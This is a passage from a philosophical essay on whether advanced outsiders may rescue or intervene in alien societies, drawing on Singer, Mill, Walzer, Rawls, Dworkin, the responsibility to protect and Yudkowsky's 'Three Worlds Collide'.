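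Singer replies that impartiality rules out discriminating against someone merely for being far away. He allows that distance can matter indirectly, because it is often easier to see what a neighbour needs and to get it to him. In at least one experiment, ordinary judgements seem to follow this pattern. People thought a nearby person had a greater obligation to warn a victim than a distant one, but only when being near made the warning more effective. When both could send a text message, the difference disappeared. This is evidence about what people think, and they could be wrong.

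Singer also argued that fast communication and transport had removed distance as a practical excuse on Earth, but it remains one between stars. If outsiders live 60 light-years from the farmers, light from the asteroid takes 60 years to reach them, so they would first see the danger ten years after the impact, too late to have a duty to prevent it. Once they have a ship or a probe in the farmers' planetary system, however, they no longer have this excuse. Even Kamm's view probably would not excuse them then. She has pointed out that the distance between helper and victim is only one of the distances that might matter, and a probe in orbit is close to the farmers even if its owners are not. Besides, if nearness only strengthens a duty, distant people still have a claim to help when nobody nearby is competing for it.

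Special ties similarly justify giving some people priority when rescuers must choose between people in need. A mother who can save only one of two drowning children may choose her own, and a spacefaring government may put its own citizens first in a famine. But if the mother has already pulled her own child out and can easily reach the other, her love for the first does not excuse leaving the second to drown. The farmers have no relatives or allies among the outsiders, so they may have to wait, but that does not justify ignoring them when help is available.

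The duty is harder to settle when others could also help. Singer rejects the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone gave that amount. He replies that this follows only if everyone else actually gives. A child in a pond is no less entitled to help because several people are standing around doing nothing. Others hold that each potential rescuer owes only a fair share, and that covering the shares of those who refuse is sometimes a separate humanitarian duty. This view is much more appealing for years of famine relief, where someone who does everyone's part bears an unfair burden, than for a rescue one person can complete with little effort. If the aliens of the zoo hypothesis are also watching the farmers, outsiders should find out whether anyone is already dealing with the asteroid, since two uncoordinated pushes in opposite directions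 could cancel out. If nobody is acting, they should deflect it themselves.

### When rescue costs almost nothing

Most people limit the duty to rescue by how much sacrifice it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes a standard complaint against consequentialism, that it would never let anyone relax and would require a person to die to save two others. Singer accepts demands close to these. He thinks people ought to work full time to relieve famine as long as it exists, and that if this sounds extreme, the fault lies with ordinary standards. Barry (2012), in *How Much for the Child?*, challenges the starting point of Singer's argument, claiming that people ordinarily have to make only a moderate sacrifice even for a child dying right in front of them. He argues that examples in which they seem to owe much more have special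 features, which he explains in terms of undue risk and shared sacrifice.

Philosophers had people with ordinary incomes in mind when they worked out these limits. An agent that can cross interstellar space could carry out many rescues with little sacrifice, so Singer, Scanlon and Barry would have little reason to disagree about whether those rescues demanded too much of the helper. But *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* examines the common principle that people must fulfil important interests when they can do so without too great a loss, and argues that what recipients lose and damage to ideals count as well as what the helper gives up. Great wealth reduces only the helper's sacrifice, not the loss to a society that loses its independence to its benefactors.

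The number of those in need may also grow without limit. Suppose that outsiders watch over 10,000 inhabited worlds, each with ten million people, and that each world faces a threat of extinction about once every 100,000 years. They would need to carry out about one rescue every ten years, which is not much for a civilization of that size. But if they also tried to prevent ordinary deaths, and people on these worlds lived for 50 years on average, they would have two billion deaths to prevent every year. The figures are invented, but they show that the size of the task depends far more on which harms count than on how many worlds there are.

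Scanlon's principle allows outsiders to stop at some point because it takes into account what they have already sacrificed, though a rich enough agent might take a very long time to reach that point. Singer's strong version has no such stopping point, but it does allow giving less now if that would do more good over time. He notes that a country giving away 40% of its national product might slow its economy so much that giving 25% would have done more good. A civilization could likewise hold back resources now to rescue more people later, but it would still be working on their behalf.

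Singer's reasoning could turn rescue into endless management, because it gives no ground for stopping at disasters. He says himself that many people die of malnutrition without any special emergency. For a farmer, dying of an infected cut is as bad as dying in an impact. If there is a reason to prevent the impact but not the infections, it must be that constant help would take away the farmers' control over their own history, while deflecting one asteroid would not. There is no exact point at which rescue becomes management, just as there is no exact number of times a parent can step in before a child stops learning to cope.

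Some rescues can also prevent the need for future ones. Singer answers the objection that famine relief only postpones starvation if population keeps growing. He replies that this would be a reason to support population control, not to do nothing. The same reasoning applies to a planet that will face more asteroids. Outsiders could clear the dangerous ones from the system in a single campaign and leave. They could also teach the farmers astronomy and rocketry so that they could protect themselves, but this would require contact and carry its dangers. Plagues and droughts may have no similar one-time solution. If so, outsiders would have to make contact, stay for good, or let some disasters happen.

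### The asteroid case

Deflecting the farmers' asteroid takes little physical effort if outsiders start early. An asteroid aimed at the centre of an Earth-sized planet has to shift by about 6,400 kilometres to miss it. Ignoring gravity, a change in speed of roughly four millimetres per second would produce that shift over 50 years. With one year left, the change would have to be about fifty times as large. Both of Singer's versions require the rescue unless deflecting the asteroid is wrong in itself or sacrifices something else that matters enough. Scanlon's principle also requires it, as does an extended Article 98, since the farmers are persons and the work puts no crew in danger.

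The act itself is hard to fault. A secret deflection overrides nobody's choice and changes nothing on the planet. Even someone who thinks doing harm is much worse than allowing it has no objection, because a successful deflection harms no one.

If the outsiders push the asteroid too weakly, it could hit a different part of the planet and kill people it would otherwise have missed. They would then have done harm rather than allowed it, and anyone who thinks that distinction matters should take the risk seriously. But the risk is a reason to start early, measure the new orbit, and push again if necessary, and 50 years leaves time for all of that. It would justify staying out only if the outsiders were so unskilled that they were more likely to move the disaster than to prevent it.

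This is why an absolute non-interference rule is harder to defend in the asteroid case than in the other three. In the slavery case, a defender can appeal to self-determination and the risk of war, and in the larvae case it is unclear what would count as success. In the asteroid case, the defender has to accept the deaths of ten million people whom the rule is supposed to protect.

A defender can grant all this and still want a rule without exceptions, because real cases will rarely be as clear as the asteroid. The next might be a volcano that will kill a third of a planet's people, and the one after that a war that one side insists will end civilization. Officers who want to help will think each case is enough like the asteroid to justify stepping in, and nobody within light-years can overrule them. Someone who has given up drinking may refuse even a single harmless glass of wine at a wedding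 for a similar reason, since a person who starts judging each glass on its merits may soon be drinking every night. If powerful outsiders are like this, a rule that sometimes lets a society die could still save more societies than letting the outsiders decide each case.

This is the best reply available, and it could be right about some outsiders. But it accepts deaths that are sure to happen in order to avoid a danger of unknown size, and it assumes that any exception must be vague. An exception could be limited to cases where a natural threat from outside would destroy the whole society and outsiders can remove the threat without contact and then leave. Neither the volcano nor the war meets those conditions. Other people can check whether the danger was real by recalculating an orbit. Article 98 is similarly limited, since it requires a captain to pull survivors out of the water but gives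 him no right to take command of their ship.

Even without the exception, we would still have to trust whoever applies the rule, because making a rule absolute does not restrain an officer who can reinterpret it. *Star Trek*'s Captain Pike needed no written exception to remove his asteroid because he reinterpreted the directive.

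## The right of an alien society to govern itself

Deflecting an asteroid leaves an alien society's laws and customs unchanged, but freeing its slaves changes its laws, its economy and probably its government. The slaveholders will object by appealing to self-determination, the claim of a community to settle its own affairs without outside force. How far that claim extends depends on why communities have it.

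One reason to let a society govern itself is that self-government is usually good for its members, who know their own needs better than foreigners do and have to live with the results. If that were the only reason, the claim to self-government would lapse wherever outsiders could reliably govern better. But members also share a way of life, with a language, a history and institutions that outsiders could destroy even while making everyone richer. They are agents too, and may have authority over their common affairs much as a person has authority over her own life. If a woman marries a man her friends dislike, they would wrong her by breaking up the marriage, even if they were right about him. On each of these accounts, the claim ultimately belongs to all the members, including the slaves.

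### Mill on freedom as a gift

Mill's *A Few Words On Non-Intervention* (1859) asks whether a free country may help another people overthrow its rulers. His answer is "as a general rule, No", because he doubts that the help would do any good, not because he thinks tyrants have a right to rule. A people shows it is ready for free institutions when enough of its members will face hardship and danger to win them. The struggle also teaches them the habits they will need, because people become attached to what they have fought for. If foreigners hand freedom to a people who would not fight for it, their own government or some general will soon take it away.

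Mill allows exceptions. A country may act in self-defence, and neighbours may impose a compromise to end a long, evenly matched civil war. Outsiders may also help a people fight foreign rule, or a tyrant whom foreign troops keep in power, because defeat by a much stronger foreign power does not show that a people is unfit to be free. When the Hungarians seemed likely to defeat Austria in 1849, Russia sent an army to crush them, and Mill thinks Britain should have threatened to join the Hungarian side.

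Mill does not extend this reasoning to slaves, but it fits them well. If a tenth of a population rises against the other nine tenths, who have the weapons, its defeat shows only that it was outnumbered and outgunned. Mill's rule was for a whole people that tolerates its rulers. He opposed slavery, and the same essay praises Britain for taxing itself £20 million to end slavery in its colonies.

The rule also depends on a guess that people do not hold on to freedom they have been given. West Germany and Japan count against this guess, since both became lasting democracies under foreign occupation after 1945, although both had some earlier experience of parliaments. An alien species might value freedom it was given as much as freedom it had won, or might not value political freedom at all.

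Mill meant his rule only for "civilized peoples". He thought that peoples he called barbarians could not be trusted to return good treatment, and that conquest would probably benefit them. He concluded that they had no rights as nations, except a right to the treatment that would soonest make them fit to become nations. On these grounds he defended Britain's annexation of the Indian state of Oude. He was not a neutral judge of who was civilized, since he had spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

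Setting a threshold of technical development can repeat this mistake. Starfleet's rule, which usually requires warp drive before contact, protects societies below the threshold, whereas Mill would let others conquer them. But both let the stronger party rank societies and decide what the lower ones may do or know. Technical skill is also poor evidence that a society can govern itself. The farmers in the asteroid case may have fair courts and village assemblies without having telescopes, and the society in the slavery case keeps slaves even though it has science.

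### Walzer's presumption and Luban's objection

Walzer, an American political philosopher, gave the rule a different basis in his book *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), then restated and defended it against four critics in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980). He argues that foreigners rarely know enough about another country's history, loyalties and resentments to judge whether its government represents its people. They must therefore presume a "fit" between the two and keep their armies out. The presumption leaves citizens free to rebel against a tyrant but bars foreigners from making that choice for them.

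Walzer illustrates this with the revolution in Nicaragua. The rebels lost a first campaign in 1978 and won a second in 1979. In between, they widened their coalition, and their new allies made them commit to the sort of government they would set up. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, that bargaining would have stopped, and the foreigners and whichever faction they backed would have shaped the new government.

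The presumption has three exceptions. Foreigners may help a distinct nation that is in active revolt against the state ruling it, and they may counter another foreign power that has already joined a civil war. They may also intervene when a government massacres or enslaves its own people. In 1980, Walzer added the expulsion of very large numbers of people to this third exception. He says that slaves cannot count as participants in any process of self-determination. He knew of no military intervention that had used enslavement even as a pretext, so nobody knows from experience how well the exception for enslavement works.

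David Luban, one of the four critics, thought these exceptions too narrow. He held that a war can be just if it defends basic rights to security and subsistence without doing disproportionate damage. On this view, Walzer's rule protects states against their own victims, because it requires foreigners to presume a fit between government and people that the victims would deny. *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban's reply to Walzer's defence, calls the unified nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression.

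Walzer replies that presuming a government legitimate does not mean approving of it. He argues that Luban's licence to fight for other people's rights would in practice go to the officials of foreign states. He also argues that rights need a political community to recognise and enforce them, so outsiders who break up a community to deliver rights may leave nobody able to uphold them.

Walzer then imagines an Algeria under a harsh religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that, if added to the water supply, would painlessly turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. Walzer is certain that Sweden should not use it, even though nobody would die and everyone's rights would be safer. Most readers will probably agree, but the example proves less about communities than he wants, because secretly giving the chemical to one person would also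 be wrong, for reasons unrelated to the independence of nations.

Luban's objection is strongest when a government hides dissent well, since hiding it then earns the government the benefit of the presumption. Walzer thinks that a government that holds out against a long insurrection must have some popular support, because its soldiers come from the country's own families and villages. But conscripts also fight out of fear, and in a species with a separate soldier caste, as termites have, the soldiers' loyalty would be little evidence of anyone else's. Walzer does allow intervention against slavery, however, and owning people would be hard to reconcile with Luban's right to security.

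### Rawls on decent peoples

John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal societies should tolerate a society that is not liberal if it is "decent", which means treating it as an equal and not pressing it to become liberal. A decent society does not attack others, respects basic human rights and consults its members, though perhaps through religious or social groups instead of equal votes. It may have a state religion and reserve high offices for believers.

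A slave society is not decent by Rawls's standard, because freedom from slavery is on his list of basic rights. He considered a similar case, a developed society resembling the Aztecs that threatens nobody but keeps its lower class as slaves. He would first try to persuade it that it could not cooperate with other peoples while it kept slaves. If it ignored sanctions and the abuses were grave enough, he would accept force. He set aside isolated, primitive societies because others have no way to influence them, but that reason would not apply to outsiders with starships.

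Rawls also accepted a duty to assist societies that lack the traditions, skills or resources to govern themselves decently. This duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still poor. Outsiders who followed Rawls instead of Singer could therefore help the farmers recover from a disaster without becoming their permanent managers.

### The responsibility to protect

Governments have tried to define when a state's claim to be left alone ends. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, the debate followed the atrocities of the 1990s in Rwanda and the Balkans, and NATO's intervention in Kosovo, which many criticised as illegal. At a 2005 summit, world leaders accepted that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states should help it do so by peaceful means.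 The leaders said they were prepared to act collectively through the UN Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and national authorities were "manifestly" failing to protect their people.

This is a political commitment, not a treaty, although it draws on existing legal duties. It does not mention slavery, but the statute of the International Criminal Court counts enslavement as a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A human government that enslaved a tenth of its people would almost certainly meet that definition.

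The hardest question is who has the authority to intervene. Kofi Annan, who was UN secretary-general when the debate began, asked whether a coalition willing to stop the Rwandan genocide should have stood by if the Security Council had not approved. The 2005 text does not permit such a coalition to act. Singer and Pawnday (2026), in *The responsibility to protect*, reject the suggestion that the principle opened the way to the American and Israeli war against Iran, because it covers only the four crimes and creates no new exceptions to international law. The American government had mainly claimed self-defence, even though Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters that January.

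States still endorse the responsibility to protect much more readily than they act on it. In June 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres called it "an unfulfilled promise", according to Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025). The General Assembly debated it again on 6 July 2026, with speakers representing 89 countries. Most reaffirmed the 2005 commitment, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026), but many complained of double standards and of vetoes that paralyse the Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* reports that 118 states support a proposal for voluntary restraint in using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Cuba objected to the principle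 itself, because no clear criteria settle who decides when it applies.

Cuba's objection would be at least as serious for interstellar intervention. Outsiders who find a slave society may have no council to consult, so one party would investigate, judge and carry out the sentence. They could still provide some of a council's safeguards by having people with nothing to gain check the evidence, and by refusing in advance any land, trade or influence that intervention might bring. But if they needed unanimous approval from every civilization within reach, one slaveholding ally of that society could block intervention, much as a veto can now.

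### What carries over to aliens

Walzer's worry about ignorance is much stronger when the outsiders are a different species. An arrangement that looks like slavery from orbit might be a stage of life in which everyone works for the old for ten years and is later served by the young. It might also be a prison or a religious order. Outsiders may not be able to tell pain from pleasure in an alien face, let alone loyalty from fear. They should therefore start by presuming that a society's arrangements suit its members better than they appear to.

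But outsiders can reduce this kind of ignorance. Visitors who can cross interstellar space can probably learn the language and watch for decades, so evidence that was worthless in the first year may be good by the thirtieth. If workers regularly risk death to escape, and their masters hunt them down, the benign explanations become hard to believe. Ignorance about politics also matters less in some cases than in others. Outsiders can know that the farmers want to avoid an asteroid impact without understanding how they choose their leaders.

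Self-determination also requires a community with some capacity to choose, which rules out the microbe and larvae cases, although some philosophers claim sovereignty for wild animals. Hive-like species are harder to judge. In one, a single mind might be spread over thousands of bodies, so that a worker was no more a slave than a hand is. In another, each worker might have its own experiences and obey out of instinct or fear. The two could look identical from outside, but the moral difference between them depends on whether a worker could want something else. Bohlander, in *Joining the “Galactic Club”*, suggests that a hive mind might have no use for rights of its members and still claim rights against other hives. That is reasonable if the hive is a single mind, but if its members are separate sentient beings, its rights against other hives do not determine how it may treat its workers.

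Bohlander also warns that aliens may have no concept of a right. This would make negotiation harder, but outsiders would still have duties towards them, just as adults have duties towards babies, who also lack the concept.

A planet may hold thousands of communities, so the one that answers a radio message may not speak for the others, and a gift to one can help it dominate the rest. Members of most societies will also disagree among themselves. Settling disagreements is most of what governing involves, so disagreement within a community does not mean that self-determination has failed. Outsiders should be slow to take sides between parties that can both argue, organise and try again after losing. Slaves cannot do these things, so their masters' victory is not a decision of the whole community.

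### The slavery case when the enslaved ask for help

Suppose the society has 100 million members, 10 million of them slaves, and already trades with the outsiders. A group of escaped slaves asks the outsiders to free the rest. The outsiders have watched long enough to be sure that this is slavery.

Walzer distrusts rebels who call for foreign troops, because the call suggests that they lack support at home. That is a fair doubt about people who claim to speak for a majority, but ten million slaves among 90 million free people could never be a majority, and they do not need to be one to have a right not to be owned. Their request for help is still good evidence that they want to be free, and the outsiders can respond by asking how much danger they would accept. A few escapees cannot speak for everyone still in captivity, so the outsiders should try to reach others there before doing anything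 that might get them killed.

A just cause does not justify every means of pursuing it. Police would be wrong to blow up a building to free the hostages inside. The outsiders can start by refusing to buy what slaves produce or to sell anything that helps to control them, and by giving refuge to those who escape. They could also pay slaveholders to free their slaves, as Britain did with its £20 million. That was unfair to the people who had been enslaved, but much better than a war. Outsiders could also offer machines that do the slaves' work, on condition that the society first abolishes slavery by law. Without that condition, slaveholders might capture more people to exchange for machines.

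War is much harder to justify. A war that killed three per cent of the population would kill three million people, many of them slaves and children. It might still be right if slavery would otherwise last for centuries and every peaceful method had failed, but not if an embargo would probably end slavery within a few years. Very powerful outsiders might disable the slaveholders' weapons and kill almost nobody, which would remove most of this objection.

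Freeing the slaves would not settle what to do next, because they would still be living among their former owners. Mill's account of Oude, for all its faults, contains a useful warning. Britain protected the local prince against every enemy, foreign and domestic, which removed his main reasons to govern well, and Mill concluded that Britain was therefore responsible for his misrule. Outsiders who guarantee the peace on an alien planet would be in the same position. They should stay until the former slaves have courts and a share of power that can protect them, and then leave. In the meantime, they should not choose the society's religion or form of government, which its members can decide together now that all of them are free to take part.

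### The slavery case when nobody knows that outsiders exist

If the slaves have never heard of the outsiders, they cannot ask for help, but their silence does not mean they would refuse it. Walzer says outsiders can always assume that the victims of slavery condemn it. The reason to free them is therefore as strong as before. But the outsiders cannot ask the slaves how much risk they would take, so they would have to infer it from what the slaves already do to escape.

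The choice of means changes a great deal more. Trade pressure, public criticism and offers of payment all require contact, which would affect everybody on the planet, including societies that have never kept slaves. The outsiders could try to work in secret instead, perhaps by leaking the design of a labour-saving machine or guiding escaped slaves to safe territory. They might even consider a version of Walzer's chemical whose only effect was to make people unwilling to own others.

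Secretly changing beliefs with a chemical could be worse than a war, even though it would kill nobody and slaveholders have no right to go on holding slaves. Outsiders who can secretly edit one belief can edit others, and nobody on the planet could notice or object if they went too far. Secrecy was harmless in the asteroid case because the farmers kept every choice they had, but here it would let the outsiders steer a society's politics while its members believed they were governing themselves. Helping runaways survive is much less troubling, because they have already decided to leave. If more is necessary, the outsiders have good reason to reveal themselves and argue openly, unless contact would probably do more damage than slavery does.

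The outsiders might also wait for the society to free its own slaves. This makes sense if a strong abolitionist movement seems close to winning, since a reform that members achieve themselves will probably provoke less resistance than one imposed by outsiders. But such predictions are unreliable, as Walzer notes of the sudden revolution in Iran, and every year of waiting means another year of slavery for ten million people. If slavery has lasted a thousand years and shows no sign of weakening, the outsiders can no longer justify waiting by saying that the society needs more time.

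## Paternalism, consent and the test of reversed roles

Slaveholders may have complaints about outsiders who free their slaves, but paternalism isn't one of them, because the outsiders are not acting for the slaveholders' good. Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

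1. it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other has not consented to it; and
3. the party does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or promote the other's interests, values or good.

An act has to meet all three. Freeing slaves gives them liberty instead of taking it away, so it is not normally paternalistic towards them either. That changes if the supposed slaves turn out to be members of a religious order who knew what they were joining. Dworkin calls a ban on making cigarettes "impure" paternalism, because it restricts the manufacturers to protect smokers from a risk the smokers have accepted. Arresting the order's leaders to protect willing members would be paternalistic in the same way.

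Secretly deflecting an asteroid the farmers don't know about is not paternalistic, because although they can neither accept nor refuse the help, it overrides none of their choices. It would be paternalistic if they had seen the asteroid coming and decided to die to fulfil a prophecy. Even then, the outsiders could say they were protecting the children and anyone who had voted to live.

Dworkin also counts lying, and withholding information that someone has a right to, as interference. By that standard, some non-interference rules are paternalistic. A doctor acts paternalistically if she hides a diagnosis from her patient because she thinks he could not bear it, and Starfleet hides the existence of other worlds from some peoples partly because it thinks they are not ready. Whether the two cases are alike depends on whether those peoples have a right to know. Visitors who merely pass a planet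 have no duty to tell its inhabitants about themselves, but the inhabitants have a much stronger claim to be told if the visitors have spent a century managing the planet's weather.

### Soft and hard paternalism

In an example from Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, he speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist would let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft view as allowing interference only when a person's choice is not substantially voluntary.

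Suppose the people of an alien village drink from a sacred spring that contains a slow poison. A soft paternalist could block the spring until the villagers understood what the water did to them, but would have to reopen it if they still wanted to drink. A hard paternalist could keep it blocked. The villagers' reasons for drinking also matter. Some may think the water cures fever, which is a factual mistake. Others may prefer a short life near their god to a long one elsewhere. Dworkin calls interference weak paternalism if it corrects people's choice of means to their own ends, and strong paternalism if it overrides the ends themselves. Knowing more chemistry than the villagers doesn't qualify outsiders to judge how much a long life is worth.

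An adult in a young civilization is still an adult, even if her society has no telescopes, and paternalism would treat her as a child. Mill thought that anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind has to justify it, whereas with children the burden falls on those who object. Arneson gives two general arguments for leaving adults alone. Allowing paternalism may do more harm than good in the long run, and it may violate a right of autonomy whatever its consequences. Dworkin adds that making one's own decisions may be part of a good life. If so, visitors who measure only health and lifespan will overestimate how much good they have done.

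### Asking for consent

Consent would remove the charge of paternalism. But asking for consent from a society that has never heard of outsiders is already contact, and may change the society more than the help would. Villagers who learn why the spring is closed also learn that beings from another world have been watching them, and they can't unlearn this even if they refuse the help. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, gives a similar reason for humans to hold off sending powerful, long-running messages to the stars, since nobody can take them back and there is no urgent reason to start. Outsiders can't take back a request for consent either, though they have less time to spare if they could cure a plague.

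They could secretly try to find out what people want by reading their letters and listening to their quarrels. This avoids contact, but it is spying. In Live Science's *First contact with aliens could easily end in genocide, scholars warn*, members of an Indigenous studies working group call for more diverse perspectives on the ethics of merely listening for alien life, though picking up stray radio signals seems much less intrusive than bugging a village.

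Outsiders might instead rely on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked. Dworkin describes a view on which paternalism is justified when all of us would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. People who know they are prone to depression, for example, might agree in advance to short-term measures against suicide. A surgeon relies on something similar when she operates on an unconscious stranger. Outsiders can be about as sure that the farmers would want the asteroid deflected, but much less sure that they would want to live for 500 years, which would upset their customs about marriage, inheritance and old age.

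The words "suitable motivation" also leave room for abuse. If outsiders assume that suitably motivated farmers would share the outsiders' values, they can conclude that the farmers would agree to anything. It is safer to imagine the farmers with better information but their own values. An actual refusal should count for more than any guess about what they would accept, just as the surgeon should change her plans if she finds a card in the patient's pocket refusing blood.

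After contact, outsiders can ask a government for consent, but it can consent only to what it has authority to decide. A king might lease an island as a landing site, but he has no authority to let outsiders alter his subjects' brains. Humans would object if others made such arrangements for them. A few people have already sent deliberate messages to other stars, and it would be absurd for visitors to claim that those messages were an invitation from everyone on Earth.

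Even a direct answer means little if people are afraid to say no. Baum and colleagues expect contact with a much more advanced civilization to go however that civilization wants. Villagers who see a ship the size of a mountain overhead may accept whatever its crew offers, even if the crew means no threat. An offer is not coercive just because it is too good to refuse, and a mother who accepts a cure for her dying child has consented. But her consent counts for less if she fears what will happen if she refuses, or if the child will need a monthly dose that only the outsiders can make, since she could then never risk offending them. Outsiders could start with small offers and withdraw any that people decline. Once people have said no a few times and nothing bad has happened, they have some reason to believe they are free to refuse.

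Hardship can also shape what people want. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive, and often illustrate them with Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Women in a society that has never taught them to read may say they have no wish to learn. If outsiders accept this, they treat an effect of the deprivation as a reason to let it continue, but if they dismiss it, they can dismiss anything people say about their own lives. The obvious solution is to open a school, make sure nobody punishes the women who attend, and see who comes. Outsiders can't test irreversible changes this way, so in those cases they should be much slower to assume that people don't mean what they say.

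### "Three Worlds Collide"

*Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts humans on both sides of these problems. He wrote it partly to illustrate points in naturalistic metaethics, which asks what moral claims are about if the world contains nothing supernatural.

In the opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets a less advanced species that the crew call the Babyeaters. A Babyeater parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but about one of them. The children, who are sentient and can talk, protest as the adults eat them. The custom began when there was too little food to raise every child, and tribes treated parents who spared their own young as traitors. The Babyeaters could now prevent the extra births, but they choose not to because they regard the sacrifice as holy. Their word for "good" literally means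 to eat children. One officer asks whether the crew could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The ship's psychologist warns that this might be even worse, because they have no concept of forgiveness and would exterminate themselves.

The crew are horrified and want to save the children. Then the Superhappies arrive, a third species far more advanced than humans, whose members share one another's feelings. They want to stop the Babyeaters too, but human pain also appalls them, especially the pain of children, who never chose to feel it. They propose that all three species change. Humans would give up pain and embarrassment, and the Babyeaters would eat their young only before they became conscious. Humans and Superhappies would also adopt this milder custom, and the Superhappies would acquire art and humour. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies destroy their ship. Akon, who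 leads the human crew, accepts because he expects the Superhappies to force the change on humanity anyway.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In *Normal Ending*, humanity goes through with the bargain. In the other, a crew member drugs Akon, and the ship makes a star explode to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity, killing about fifteen billion people.

### Which principle separates the two interventions

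Many readers will want to say that humans may save the Babyeater children but the Superhappies may not abolish human pain. The obvious principle to try is harm to others. Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an older essay with the same title as his encyclopedia entry, starts from Mill's claim that people may use power against someone only to protect others, and never merely for that person's own good. This allows humans to stop the Babyeaters, who are killing others, and forbids the Superhappies to remove an adult's pain for her own benefit.

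But Mill was writing about adults, and the Superhappies' argument is mainly about children. Human parents let their children feel pain that the Superhappies could remove. The parents could answer that they only allow most of this pain, whereas Babyeaters kill their children themselves. But allowing harm can also be wrong. If a father refused an anaesthetic for his daughter's operation because he thought suffering built character, most people would want someone to overrule him. The parents could also argue that pain is useful, since children born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, but the Superhappies might be able to supply a painless warning signal instead. So the harm principle protects human adults from alteration, but gives the Superhappies a reasonable case for relieving severe pain in human children.

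Another candidate is informed endorsement, which allows outsiders to change people's lives only if those people would approve, knowing the relevant facts and keeping their own values. Humans who value being able to feel pain could reject the Superhappies' plan, and the Babyeater children would welcome rescue. The adult Babyeaters would object, but they have no right to refuse help on behalf of the children they are about to eat. Informed endorsement therefore still needs the harm principle to explain whose refusal counts.

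The approval also has to come before the change. Humans without pain might well be glad to have lost it, but that would prove little if the change itself had made them glad. The Babyeaters could reply that children who survive grow up to believe in the sacrifice, so the others would have approved too if they had lived. Human parents use similar reasoning when they hold down a screaming toddler for a vaccination. But the toddler will grow up and can judge whether her parents were right, while the Babyeater children who are eaten never get the chance to approve or object.

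This also suggests a fairer offer. The Superhappies could treat severe pain in children and let each human decide about the rest as an adult. In a later discussion of *Three Worlds Decide*, the part of the story in which they propose the bargain, one reader calls them inconsistent because they blame human adults for ignoring what children want, then ignore what the adults want. Another reader doubts that Akon, an unexceptional decision-maker, is a good choice to negotiate for a species as divided as humanity.

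A less successful principle is continuity of identity, which forbids outsiders to change people so deeply that they are no longer the same people. If it protects whole cultures, it protects the Babyeaters, whose idea of goodness is built around eating children, and slaveholders could claim the same protection. If it protects only individuals, it may not rule out the Superhappies' plan, since someone who takes a painkiller every day is still herself. The principle is more useful for choosing how to stop the Babyeaters. Humans could prevent the extra births, which would restrict the adults but leave their minds alone, while the Superhappies would rewrite what the adults want. Preventing births would also kill far fewer people than a war, but even a war would be easier to justify here than in the slavery case, because about 99 children die for every one who grows up.

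The principles of harm to others and informed endorsement together support most of the conclusions readers want. They permit humans to save the Babyeater children and forbid the Superhappies to alter unwilling adults, but they do not entitle human parents to let their children suffer for no good reason.

### When one civilization makes way for another

The Superhappies want all three species to survive. *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* (Baum, 2010) examines cases in which a civilization might prefer to die out. Baum calls an ethic universalist if it values everyone equally, whether human or extraterrestrial. Universalist civilizations can still value different things, such as happiness or flourishing ecosystems.

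According to Baum, the outcome of a meeting depends on whether the two civilizations need the same resources, value the same things and are equally efficient at producing them, and on whether one can destroy the other. They might fight, ignore each other or cooperate, or one might sacrifice itself for the other.

Suppose that humans and aliens each hold 50 of the 100 star systems within reach, and that each system gives humans one unit of happiness or aliens three. The total is 200 units. If humans disappeared and the aliens took over their systems, it would rise to 300, so humans who cared only about total happiness would have a reason to let that happen. A similar problem in philosophy involves the utility monster, a creature that gets so much out of whatever it consumes that total welfare is highest when everyone else feeds themselves to it. Baum points out that meeting aliens could make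 this a real problem.

In his 2016 paper, he adds a stranger case in which the aliens value ecosystems and decide that humans are better at looking after them. Humans would then want to die so that the happier aliens could spread, while the aliens would want to die so that humans could spread, and each might race to destroy itself first. They could surely do better by talking, since the aliens could live happily on planets whose ecosystems humans maintained, giving both sides much of what they valued.

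Baum admits that the race sounds absurd but thinks it may be another case of sacrifice for the greater good. The comparison leaves out consent, because a soldier who throws himself on a grenade gives up his own life, while a government that destroyed its civilization would kill millions of people who had never agreed to die. Humans could avoid this by unanimously agreeing to have no more children and living out their lives, though unanimity among billions of people is hard to imagine. They would also need to be sure that the aliens were happier. Baum warns against being fooled by misinformation, and if a civilization were known to make way for happier neighbours, every neighbour would have a reason to exaggerate its own happiness.

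*Earth-Cosmos Binary*, a later compromise proposed by Baum and Owe (2022), would preserve Earth and its surroundings for the life already there and use the rest of the cosmos to produce as much value as possible. Nobody on Earth would have to die for the greater good. But if aliens adopted a similar plan for their own planet, Earth would be part of the cosmos they used, so a fair version would have to protect every inhabited world.

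### The test of reversed roles

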